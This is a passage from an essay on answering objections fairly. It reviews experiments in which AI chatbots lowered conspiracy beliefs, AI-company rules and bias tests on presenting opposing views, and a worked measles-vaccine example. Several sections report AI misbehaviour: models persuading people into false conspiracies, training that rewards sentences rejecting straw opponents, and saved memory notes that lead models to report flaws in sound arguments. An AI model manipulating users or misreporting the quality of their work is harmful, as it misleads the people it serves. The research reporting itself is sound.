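Menzner and Leidner also describe inoculation theory, which holds that people can build resistance to persuasion by seeing a weakened version of a persuasive argument along with a refutation. Studies of inoculation have mostly found that people get better at recognising misleading techniques, but this does not always make them resist those techniques, and the benefit fades over time.

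This gives a teacher dealing with a false claim a reason to start with a simple version and answer it thoroughly. The implication is more troubling when the strong version of an objection is correct. If the theory holds there too, a reader who has seen the council refute the claim about vanishing books may be harder to persuade when she reads the librarian's letter, even though the letter makes a good argument.

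### A direct comparison

None of these experiments gave some readers the popular version of an objection and others the strongest version that people hold. The conclusions about which version to answer therefore rest on analogies with experiments about references, sticks, candidates and panels of experts.

A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give four groups an article defending the same proposal. Two groups would read a reply to the popular objection, and two would read a reply to the strongest objection that people actually hold. In each pair, one group's article would also explain why the writer chose that objection. Readers would then estimate how likely it is that a better objection exists, rate how good most objectors' reasons are, and judge whether the proposal is right. Asking all three questions matters because an article could improve a reader's answer to one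 while making another worse.

Labeling the objection as merely the most common one would be the most informative part. If Harris and Barnett are right that readers draw inferences from what a writer leaves out, the label should remove most of the damage. If Fernbach is right that a weak reason crowds out better ones, the label should make little difference, and the writer would have to describe the stronger objection as well.

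## AI conversations that answer a believer's own reasons

An author writing for thousands of readers has to guess which version of an objection they hold, but someone talking to one person can ask. Suppose the councillor meets a resident who opposes her plan to abolish library fines because he is forgetful and, he says, only the fine gets his own books back on time. He doesn't think people will keep the books, and he has never read the retired librarian's letter about waiting lists. The councillor could offer to text him a reminder, which would answer his objection but not the popular version or the strongest held version.

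A third choice is to answer the version of the objection that the other person holds. Psychologists have tested this by having AI chatbots argue with people who believe conspiracy theories.

### The 2024 experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had failed because the replies were too general. Two people may believe the same theory because of different evidence, and a standard rebuttal can address neither person's evidence. A chatbot can draw on information about almost any theory and reply to whatever evidence a believer mentions.

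The procedure had four steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then the evidence that had convinced them.
2. An AI model condensed the belief into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The model received the participant's own words and rating, with instructions to persuade that person out of the belief. They exchanged messages for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average.
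4. Participants rated the same sentence again.

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's latest version of GPT-4 in early 2024 and is now far behind the leading systems. The participants were Americans paid to answer online surveys. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 40 percent of them to a control group that talked with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

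In the first experiment, belief fell by 21 percent among people who discussed their theory and by 1 percent in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. More than a quarter of the first group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. The difference in the second experiment was 12.3 points. The conversations had less effect on people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview, but their belief still fell about 6 points more than the control group's.

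Costello and colleagues contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months. About a third had dropped out by the second follow-up, at similar rates in both groups. Among those who stayed, belief had not risen again.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the participants' thousands of conversations and rated 127 of them true and one misleading. The sample covered all the main types of theory, but not every conversation, so the German broadcaster DW overstated the check when it reported that every response participants received had been verified.

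In 2026 the journal Science, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the paper and the analysis code applied different rules for excluding participants. Costello and his co-authors had reported the problems themselves. They say the corrected results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, posted in September 2026, has 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and its summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20 percent. The more exact figures above come from the original paper.

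Repeating the experiment is a better check than reanalysing it. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The original team ran most of the other repetitions.

### Three reasons for one belief

People who think the American government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001 often say that the planes could not have brought down the World Trade Center because jet fuel cannot burn hot enough to melt steel. Costello, Pennycook and Rand summarise the chatbot's answer in *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, the Slovenian version of their article for MIT Technology Review. The chatbot agrees that jet fuel cannot melt steel, but cites the American Institute of Steel Construction, according to which burning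 jet fuel gets hot enough to cut steel's strength by more than half, and that is enough to make a tower collapse.

The jet fuel argument is the popular version, but the strongest version that believers hold is probably about World Trade Center 7, a nearby 47-storey building that collapsed the same afternoon without being hit by a plane. Federal investigators concluded in 2008 that fire had brought it down, but they accepted that it was in free fall for a little over two seconds. Some architects and engineers still dispute their explanation. The chatbot's point about jet fuel doesn't answer this version, because no jet fuel was burning in that building.

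Other believers have a different reason. In a later experiment, some participants thought that Israeli agents had carried out the September 11 attacks. Rand's slides for a talk, *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, list what the model told them, including that the FBI had cleared the "dancing Israelis", a group of men whom a witness had reported celebrating as the towers burned. A believer who relies on that story needs to hear this, but someone who started from the melting point of steel may never have heard of the men, and the reply would only give him a new suspicion.

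If someone's only reason for a belief turns out to be bad, they should become less confident in it, even if other people have better reasons. Answering that reason is therefore a fair way to change their mind. But it doesn't refute every version of the theory. Someone who gives up a 9/11 conspiracy theory because the jet fuel argument fails could hear about the collapse of the third building the next day and change their mind back.

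If the chatbot doesn't mention a better argument for his theory, he may also be too quick to conclude that there isn't one, because a chatbot that has just quoted an engineering institute seems well informed. But its instructions were to persuade people, and it could persuade someone who relies on the jet fuel argument without mentioning the third building. Nobody has measured how often participants drew this inference.

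### Removing one ingredient at a time

The conversations had several features that could explain their success. The AI was polite, it appeared neutral, it wrote at length, and it supplied many facts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed these features one at a time, with 1,290 participants and a model from the GPT-4 family:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
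|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Belief rated before participants described their evidence | 10.3 |
| Participant's evidence left out of the rated sentence | 13.3 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

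Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. Each comparison had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller ones.

Without facts, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as a request that people who doubted the official account of 11 September think of the victims and first responders. Its conversations contained fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed reasoning and sources as well as facts, so the result shows that the three together matter, but not which matters most.

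In the standard procedure, the sentence participants rate might say that the government staged the attacks *because* jet fuel cannot melt steel. A participant could lower his rating after learning that the part about steel was irrelevant, while remaining just as sure that the government staged the attacks. The version that left the participant's evidence out of the sentence rules out this explanation, because belief fell at least as far when people rated only the theory. They seem to have doubted the theory itself once their reason for it failed.

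The messenger seems to matter less than the facts. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and also varied how human the replies sounded. Rand's slides show no significant difference between the AI and the supposed expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) go further in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluding that chatbots reduce these beliefs even though people know they are talking to an AI. Their separate team includes Philipp Schmid, who tested public rebuttals of science denial with Cornelia Betsch. Trust in AI made some difference in the original team's experiments, but people with low trust still changed their minds by about 11 points more than the control group.

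Other models have produced similar results on other subjects. In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand describes an experiment in which 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belief fell by 16.5 percent after the debunking conversation, more than in either comparison group, one of which talked with a version of the model that tried to debunk the theory without evidence or arguments. People who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably. Rand's slides also list effects on climate change beliefs, intentions to vaccinate children, and how people divided real money between charities. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report in *Dialogues on Democracy* that conversations tailored to a person's beliefs reduced false beliefs about election fraud.

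### Tailoring or information

The team's original explanation was that the AI has a great deal of information and fits it to the believer. *Just the Facts* supports the first part of that explanation better than the second. In every version, the model had information about what the participant believed and why. The version without facts still addressed the participant's own theory, but it had little effect. No version supplied plenty of facts while ignoring the participant's reasons.

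The facts and the tailoring are hard to separate because a fact is often useful only to someone with a particular doubt. For example, one of the model's claims was that the Apollo astronauts' flag had a horizontal rod along the top to hold it out. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the flag was waving in a breeze, but it doesn't help someone who thinks radiation would have killed the crew.

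*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested personalisation more directly, on political issues. They tried three methods. In the simplest, they gave the model each participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models further on examples that included such explanations and facts like age and party. In the third, they used another model, trained on the same kinds of personal information, to select the most persuasive replies. Personalisation added little to persuasion compared with using larger models or training them to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations and found that whatever made a model more persuasive also tended to make it state more such claims.

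This is some evidence against tailoring, but it is weaker than it looks. A model given no information about someone in advance can still answer the reasons she types during the conversation. The experiments measured the added effect of giving the model her reasons beforehand, which may be very small. Political opinions also differ from conspiracy beliefs, which often depend on a few specific claims that facts can contradict.

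In *Just the Facts*, brief replies worked at least as well as standard ones, though they had about half as many words and a third fewer factual claims. Costello and colleagues think the right evidence may matter more than the amount.

A second experiment used OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2. Some participants had the usual conversation, while others received a single message that answered their stated reasons, with no chance to reply. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and 11.8 after the single message, compared with 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. The message had an estimated 79 percent of the conversation's effect, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 100 percent. So the AI needs to learn a person's reasons but may not need to argue back and forth about them.

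Researchers could test tailoring properly by sending some participants a message the AI had written for them, and others a message it had written for somebody who believed the same theory for a different reason. Both groups would get equally detailed facts, but only the first would get facts about their own reasons.

### A conversation against a fact sheet

The closest existing comparison is in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited people who suspected a conspiracy, first in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some discussed their suspicions with an AI, some read a list of known facts about the event, and some talked to the AI about an unrelated subject. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks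 conspiracy theories* adds that the list had 15 items with citations and that the AI models were versions of Google's Gemini.

In both experiments, the conversation lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points compared with the unrelated chat. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment. The list alone therefore lowered belief by only about 1 point.

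However, the list of facts only described what had happened, while the AI argued why the facts counted against a conspiracy. A good article rebutting the most common suspicion might do much better than the list, even without addressing any particular reader's reasons.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and reasoning than in conversations about older theories. It asked more questions, such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?", and more often pointed out that unanswered questions are not evidence of a plot. The conversations still reduced belief, though by less than in the experiments on older theories. This complicates the claim that facts are essential. But the model could still reason about what participants had written, which the version without facts had been told not to do.

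Changing someone's mind about one conspiracy theory does not reliably make them more sceptical of the next. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed the first with the AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden, but that analysis was not planned in advance. In a planned analysis after a mass shooting at a Michigan church that followed Kirk's murder, Costello and colleagues found that people who had discussed the murder with the AI were no less likely to suspect a conspiracy behind the shooting. This is the closest result to a failed replication in this line of work, though the same people scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month later.

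### Writing for many readers

The method depends on asking each person first, so an author can't use it to choose which version to answer in an article. It also needs people who are willing to talk. According to NZ Herald's *Chats with AI bots found to damp conspiracy theory beliefs*, Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon, who wrote a commentary on the 2024 paper, said the main obstacle was getting firm believers to engage with such a program at all. The study's participants had signed up for a paid survey, but a believer who distrusts scientists has little reason to visit a website called DebunkBot, the team's public version of the program.

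Giving everyone the same text can have some effect. WashU (2026) reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology gave American voters a short AI-written article about a rumour of election fraud or hacking, then an article promoting the rumour. On a 10-point scale, those who had read the first article were 0.55 points less confident in the rumour than those who had read about remote work. The effect was smaller a week later. These readers were ordinary voters, most of whom may never have believed the rumour, so the figure is not directly comparable with the results for committed believers.

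An author with enough space can come closer to answering readers' own reasons by covering several of them under separate headings, so that each reader can find the relevant one. Talk.Origins Archive does this for creationist claims, with a separate entry for the question about apes. But the author still has to find out which reasons people have, and someone whose reason isn't listed gets no answer. The first step of the 2024 procedure could help identify those reasons. Before writing her article, the councillor could ask a few hundred residents why they want to keep the fines, and she might find that many of them are forgetful.

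### Persuading people of falsehoods

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used almost the same procedure to argue for and against conspiracy theories. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued against it or one that argued for it. The AI could also talk people into believing the theory. Participants who had heard false claims learned this afterwards and had a second conversation in which the AI corrected those claims.

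These people started out undecided, so the experiments don't show that an AI could convert a firm sceptic, but they still show that a change of mind is poor evidence about who was right. If an AI can move undecided people towards a false theory as well as away from it, the 16.8-point fall in the first experiment doesn't show that the participants' theories were false. Evidence that they were false has to come from sources such as metallurgy or FBI records, and the fact-checker's work is more relevant to that question than the ratings are.

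The 2024 experiments included a small test of whether the AI could also argue people out of a true belief. About 1 percent of the participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The model had the same instructions to change their minds, but their belief did not fall significantly. This is only limited reassurance, because so few people named a true conspiracy that the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

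## Rules and tests for how AI assistants present objections

The chatbots that argued with conspiracy believers had instructions to change the believers' minds. An ordinary AI assistant usually has no such instructions when someone asks it for the case against a policy or medical treatment. Its answer depends partly on its developer's general rules about fairness and accuracy. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their rules.

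### The written rules

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI warned that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

Much of the Spec consists of defaults. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, the model may drop a guideline when the context suggests that the user would want it to, but firmer defaults hold until a user or developer explicitly overrides them. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI kept objectivity among the firmer standards in October. A user can ask for a one-sided case, but the model should not supply one just because it guesses that she would like to hear it.

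In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the main instructions about objections are under the heading "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as helping people make their own decisions without steering them towards an agenda. When strong evidence clearly answers a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should give that answer.

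When a topic involves several viewpoints, OpenAI wants the model to describe the significant ones, try to present the strongest arguments for each, and explain "the level of support for each view". The model should not give undue weight to opinions that lack factual support. If a user asks for one particular perspective, the model should generally provide it, adding context if that perspective assumes something that contradicts well-established facts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further clarification in August 2026 about how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

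Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of deep political and moral divisions. Anthropic wants Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold them would "recognize and endorse", but adds that "none of this licenses false balance". Claude should keep its opinions to itself mainly on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

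The two companies therefore agree closely about settled facts, and both use the shape of the Earth as an example. They differ more about how to present opposing views. Both ask for the strongest case, but Anthropic also wants people who hold the view to recognise that case as their own, which combines a steelman with something like Bryan Caplan's ideological Turing test. These two requirements can conflict. Most residents who oppose the library plan, for example, would not recognise the librarian's argument as theirs, though many would probably endorse it after reading her letter.

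Neither company tells its model to distinguish how common an objection is from how good it is. OpenAI's phrase "the level of support for each view" comes closer, but "support" can mean the number of people who hold a view or the amount of evidence for it. Many people believe the claim about vanishing library books, though there is little evidence for it. OpenAI's remark about factual support suggests that it mainly means evidence. The word "significant" is ambiguous in the same way. Trudy Govier counted an objection as significant if it was logically serious or if the audience took it seriously. A model that follows OpenAI's wording could list both kinds of objection together without telling the reader which is which.

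thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes an example from the October revision. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. In the answer OpenAI approves of, the model reports that supporters think the decision restores responsibility to judges, and that critics expect weaker expert regulation and more lawsuits. In the answer it rejects, the model describes the decision as Democrats might, without mentioning that it has done so.

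thezvi complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. This one is fairly obvious too, since few people would defend the slanted answer. The approved answer also attributes its objections to "critics", without indicating who they are or whether this is their most common complaint or their best one. Such critics do exist, so the answer isn't a hollow man, but a reader can't tell that from the wording.

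A contribution to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, on LessWrong, proposes a different way to avoid vague even-handedness, in which the model separates factual claims from value judgments and points out conflicts between values. This would help the council, because whether fines bring popular titles back on time is a factual question, while how to weigh a slower queue against a poor family's fine is partly a question of values. But it doesn't help with an objection that is entirely factual, widely believed and wrong.

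### Tests with mirrored prompts

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that it had run on its own models and several competitors'. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work from opposite political sides, such as persuasive essays for and against a policy. Some pairs ask for stories, jokes or analyses of research.

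Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

- even-handedness, meaning that the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence;
- opposing perspectives, meaning that an answer acknowledges the other side, for instance with counterarguments or qualifications;
- refusals.

Anthropic reported these scores for even-handedness:

| Model | Pairs graded even-handed |
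|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences among the top scores are too small to mean much. Scores for acknowledging opposing views were far lower, with Claude Opus 4.1 highest at 46 percent. Readers might distrust a company that grades its competitors with its own model, so Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of a sample, while human graders agreed with one another on 85 percent. All six models now have successors, and Anthropic has kept reporting the same measures when it releases new versions of Claude.

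A month earlier, OpenAI had published its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which presents it as a way to make the Spec's commitment to objectivity measurable. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts, with five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, stating political opinions as its own, covering the perspectives unequally, and refusing without good reason.

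OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real replies showed any political bias. That figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, and most questions, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets, give it little opportunity to show political bias.

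Both tests can catch a serious fault. If a model writes an eloquent essay for one party's tax policy and three grudging sentences for the other's, users have good reason to distrust it. But equal treatment is fair only if the two sides' arguments are about equally good.

Suppose one prompt in a pair asks for an essay arguing that measles vaccination benefits healthy children, and the other asks for one arguing that it harms them. An accurate model could support the first essay with many large studies. It could describe some rare side effects in the second, but it ought to mention that they don't outweigh the benefits for most children. A grader looking for equal depth and equally strong evidence should mark this pair down. The model could raise its score by padding the second essay with bad studies or by leaving good ones out of the first.

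Either change would make the answers worse, so on this pair the test rewards false balance, which Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to avoid. The effect on the overall scores depends on how many of the 150 topics have one side that the evidence clearly favours. Many partisan disputes are partly about values, and equal effort is a reasonable standard for those.

OpenAI partly avoids the problem by counting unequal coverage as a fault only where several legitimate perspectives exist and the user has not asked for just one. But the grader then has to decide which perspectives are legitimate, and critics who suspect the model of bias are likely to suspect the grader too.

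Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives has a different weakness. It depends on whether the other side appears, so a weak man can satisfy it. An essay in favour of the library plan could get credit for mentioning the residents' fear about vanishing books, even if it dismissed that fear in a sentence.

For a fairer test, researchers could invent a dispute in which the evidence favours one side, then write two versions with the same evidence, attributing the weaker case to Democrats in one and to Republicans in the other. An unbiased model would favour the stronger case by the same amount in both versions. A politically biased model would treat the weaker case more favourably when it was attributed to one party than to the other.

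### The range of arguments in model essays

Neither test measures whether a model finds the best objections. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people with essays by AI models on the same questions. They took 195 debates from the New York Times, with 1,039 short essays by invited writers, and 61 longer forums from the Boston Review. They gave the questions to models from five companies. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which ones substantially overlapped. Its judgments of overlap agreed with those of each of two human annotators 93 percent of the time.

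Within a New York Times debate, 65.3 percent of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. When Kim and colleagues asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

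The newspaper's editors chose those nine writers, presumably hoping they would disagree. Nine members of the public might have repeated one another much more. The comparison is therefore better evidence that models from different companies resemble each other than that they vary less than ordinary people do.

Asking for variety helped only partly. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments. Pooling the essays from all five models raised the share to 73.9 percent. The pooled essays included 98.1 percent of the arguments that more than one person had made and 67.8 percent of those that only one person had made.

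This last comparison matters most to anyone who uses a chatbot to look for objections, because the models were good at finding arguments that several people made but more likely to miss those that only one person made. The librarian's letter is an example of the second kind. Some of the arguments made by only one writer were probably bad, since Kim and colleagues measured how distinctive the arguments were and did not rate their quality. But a councillor who asks a chatbot for objections to her plan should still read the local paper.

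The models also produced arguments that no human contributor had made. Depending on the model, 48 to 60 percent of the main arguments in the varied sets overlapped with a human one. Other people may hold the rest, since each debate had only about five writers, but a user can't tell from such a list which objections have real proponents and which the model has reconstructed.

Even when essays shared a main argument, the models supported it with the same reasons more often than people did. Only 9.1 percent of the models' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41 percent of the human ones. The models' reasons tended to be general and hedged, while people used more concrete ones. A vague objection such as "Some borrowers may be affected" is harder to check than the librarian's claim about new and popular titles, which can be compared with the library's records.

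### Rejecting positions that nobody holds

The phrase "rather than" can produce a hollow man in a single sentence. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted how often it appears in research papers on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Papers from 2019 used it 0.13 times per 1,000 words, and papers from 2026 used it 0.99 times, more than seven times as often. It was even more common in papers they had GPT models write from the titles and abstracts of real ones.

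Most uses of "rather than" are harmless, but the phrase is a problem when a writer uses it to reject an alternative that no competent colleague would propose. For example, "we test the system on data rather than assuming that it is perfect" makes ordinary practice sound like an improvement on somebody's mistake. The writer doesn't attribute the mistake to anyone, so no one can object to being misrepresented.

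Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which group of papers each came from. They labelled almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about a tenth of the 2026 uses. Annoying uses described the rejected alternative less favourably, and the researchers more often judged it a straw man. But the two labellers seldom agreed about which uses were annoying, and both knew what the study was looking for, so their labels are much weaker evidence than the rise in frequency.

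Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, rewarding the one that a human or automated judge prefers. In the public datasets they examined, judges favoured answers containing the phrase, and telling a model to be honest made it use the phrase more. A sentence that rules out a misunderstanding can look careful to a judge reading one answer, who doesn't see how tiresome such sentences become with repetition. This explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, rewarding answers that sound careful encourages models to invent opponents who reason badly.

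### How a saved request distorts criticism

An assistant may also find faults in an argument because of an earlier conversation, since many assistants now keep notes about their users between sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment on requests for tougher criticism. The user describes a setback, such as failing an exam after feedback missed her errors, and is frustrated that she was reassured when she needed correcting. The model writes a note for later use, then receives it in a new session with a different piece of work to evaluate.

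Liang and colleagues gave five Claude models 40 sound arguments. Without a note, each model reported flaws in at most 4 percent of them. With a note, the rate rose to 65 percent for Sonnet 5, 61 percent for Opus 4.7, 54 percent for Fable 5 and 46 percent for Opus 4.8. These increases are very large, even allowing for the small set of arguments.

Most of the notes went beyond the user's request. About 92 percent included an explicit rule for evaluating her work, and most read as standing preferences. A user who wants her errors pointed out has not asked the model to find errors that don't exist.

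Notes from people who had asked for kindness had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Sonnet 4.6 missed 26 percent of the fallacies in users' arguments with such a note and 21 percent without. Three of the five models became significantly worse at spotting fallacies.

Suppose the councillor once asked her assistant for blunt criticism, and now asks whether her reply to the librarian is fair. The assistant might accuse her of attacking a straw man even though she has reported the letter accurately. It can't check her account unless she pastes in the letter.

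OpenAI's October revision partly addresses this. Infobae reports new guidance on using memory and context proportionately, which thezvi describes as an instruction not to overgeneralise from what the model knows about a user. Written guidance may not be enough, since Liang and colleagues found that models could overgeneralise even from a plain transcript of the earlier session.

### A request for the case against measles vaccination

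Suppose the mother of a one-year-old asks an assistant for the case against measles vaccination. Doctors usually give the vaccine as part of MMR, a combined injection against measles, mumps and rubella.

In the United States, official statements about vaccines and autism no longer all agree. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website, stating that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based because studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. The World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed the research the next month and reaffirmed that there was no causal link.

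The CDC's position on measles changed much less than its position on autism. It now advises giving children under four their chickenpox vaccine separately from MMR, because a single injection covering all four diseases causes more seizures. In January 2026, it cut the list of diseases it recommends vaccinating every child against from 17 to 11, but kept measles on it. An assistant that took its facts about autism from the CDC's website would have had to change its answer in November 2025, although no new study had overturned the earlier studies.

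An assistant could refute only the claim about autism. That claim became famous through a 1998 paper about 12 children, which the Lancet later retracted. The best single piece of evidence against the claim is a 2019 Danish study by Anders Hviid and colleagues, who followed 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The rate of diagnosis among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02.

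About 1 percent of the children in the study received a diagnosis, so this margin runs from roughly 15 fewer cases per 10,000 vaccinated children to 2 more. The researchers also found no increase among children whose siblings had autism, which answers the suggestion that the vaccine harms only a small number of susceptible children. The CDC is right that studies have not ruled out every possible effect. No study of this kind could, but this one shows that any effect must be very small.

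All of that would be accurate, but it would still be a weak man if the assistant presented it as the whole case against the vaccine. In a 2025 survey by the Washington Post and the health research group KFF, American parents who had skipped or delayed a vaccine most often cited worry about side effects as a major reason. This answer would not help a mother who has read that MMR can cause seizures. A mother who hasn't read that might conclude that there are no real risks, and lose trust in the assistant when she learns otherwise.

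A second answer overstates the opposition. The assistant lists autism, "overloaded" immune systems and the supposed advantages of natural infection, quotes a few dissenting doctors, and tells her that parents must weigh both sides. She asked for the case against, and OpenAI lets an explicit request override a default. But she would end up believing that doctors are divided. Derek Koehler's experiments suggest that telling her how few dissenters there are might not fully correct that impression.

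The third answer starts with how common the autism claim is. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 13 percent of Americans thought that vaccines cause autism, up from 6 percent in 2015, and about half were unsure. The assistant can say that this is a widely held belief, explain in two sentences why the Danish study counts against it, and then turn to harms that the vaccine really does cause. These are the usual estimates from American health authorities:

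| Event | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Seizure caused by fever after the vaccine | 1 in 3,000 to 4,000 doses |
| Temporary shortage of platelets, which help blood to clot | 1 in 30,000 to 40,000 doses |
| Severe allergic reaction to the vaccine | A few in a million doses |
| Hospital stay, if an unvaccinated person catches measles | 1 in 5 |
| Brain inflammation from measles | 1 in 1,000 cases |
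| Death of a child from measles | 1 to 3 in 1,000 cases |

The seizures are frightening but almost never cause lasting harm. Because the vaccine contains a weakened live virus, doctors do not give it to pregnant women or to people with severely weakened immune systems. For a child with a severely weakened immune system, the case against this vaccine is correct, so the assistant should mention it.

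For a healthy child, the strongest version of the objection that people actually hold is probably that measles has become too rare to justify even a small risk. The rates in the table allow a rough check. If 1 in 10,000 of a million unvaccinated children caught measles, there would be 100 cases, about 20 hospital stays and probably no deaths. Vaccinating all million would cause about 250 to 330 seizures from fever and 25 to 33 platelet shortages, so a parent who was sure that the risk of measles would stay this low could make a respectable argument for waiting.

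If 1 in 100 catches measles, there are 10,000 cases, about 2,000 hospital stays, 10 children with brain inflammation and 10 to 30 deaths. In 2025 Gaines County in Texas had 414 confirmed cases among roughly 22,000 residents, or nearly 1 in 50, and most of the patients were unvaccinated. The whole country had more than 2,000 cases and three deaths that year. The argument from rarity depends on other parents vaccinating their children, and it gets weaker as more people act on it. A mother also can't delay the decision until she knows which situation she is in, because measles spreads quickly and a child needs a week or two after the injection to develop protection.

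An assistant that gave this third answer would have told her which objection is popular, which is strongest and how well each holds up. It would also have given her more reasons against vaccination than the first answer did, but better grounds for going ahead. Someone who accepts all these figures may still object to compulsory vaccination laws. The assistant can mention that objection separately, because it concerns what a government may require of parents, while she asked whether to vaccinate her child.
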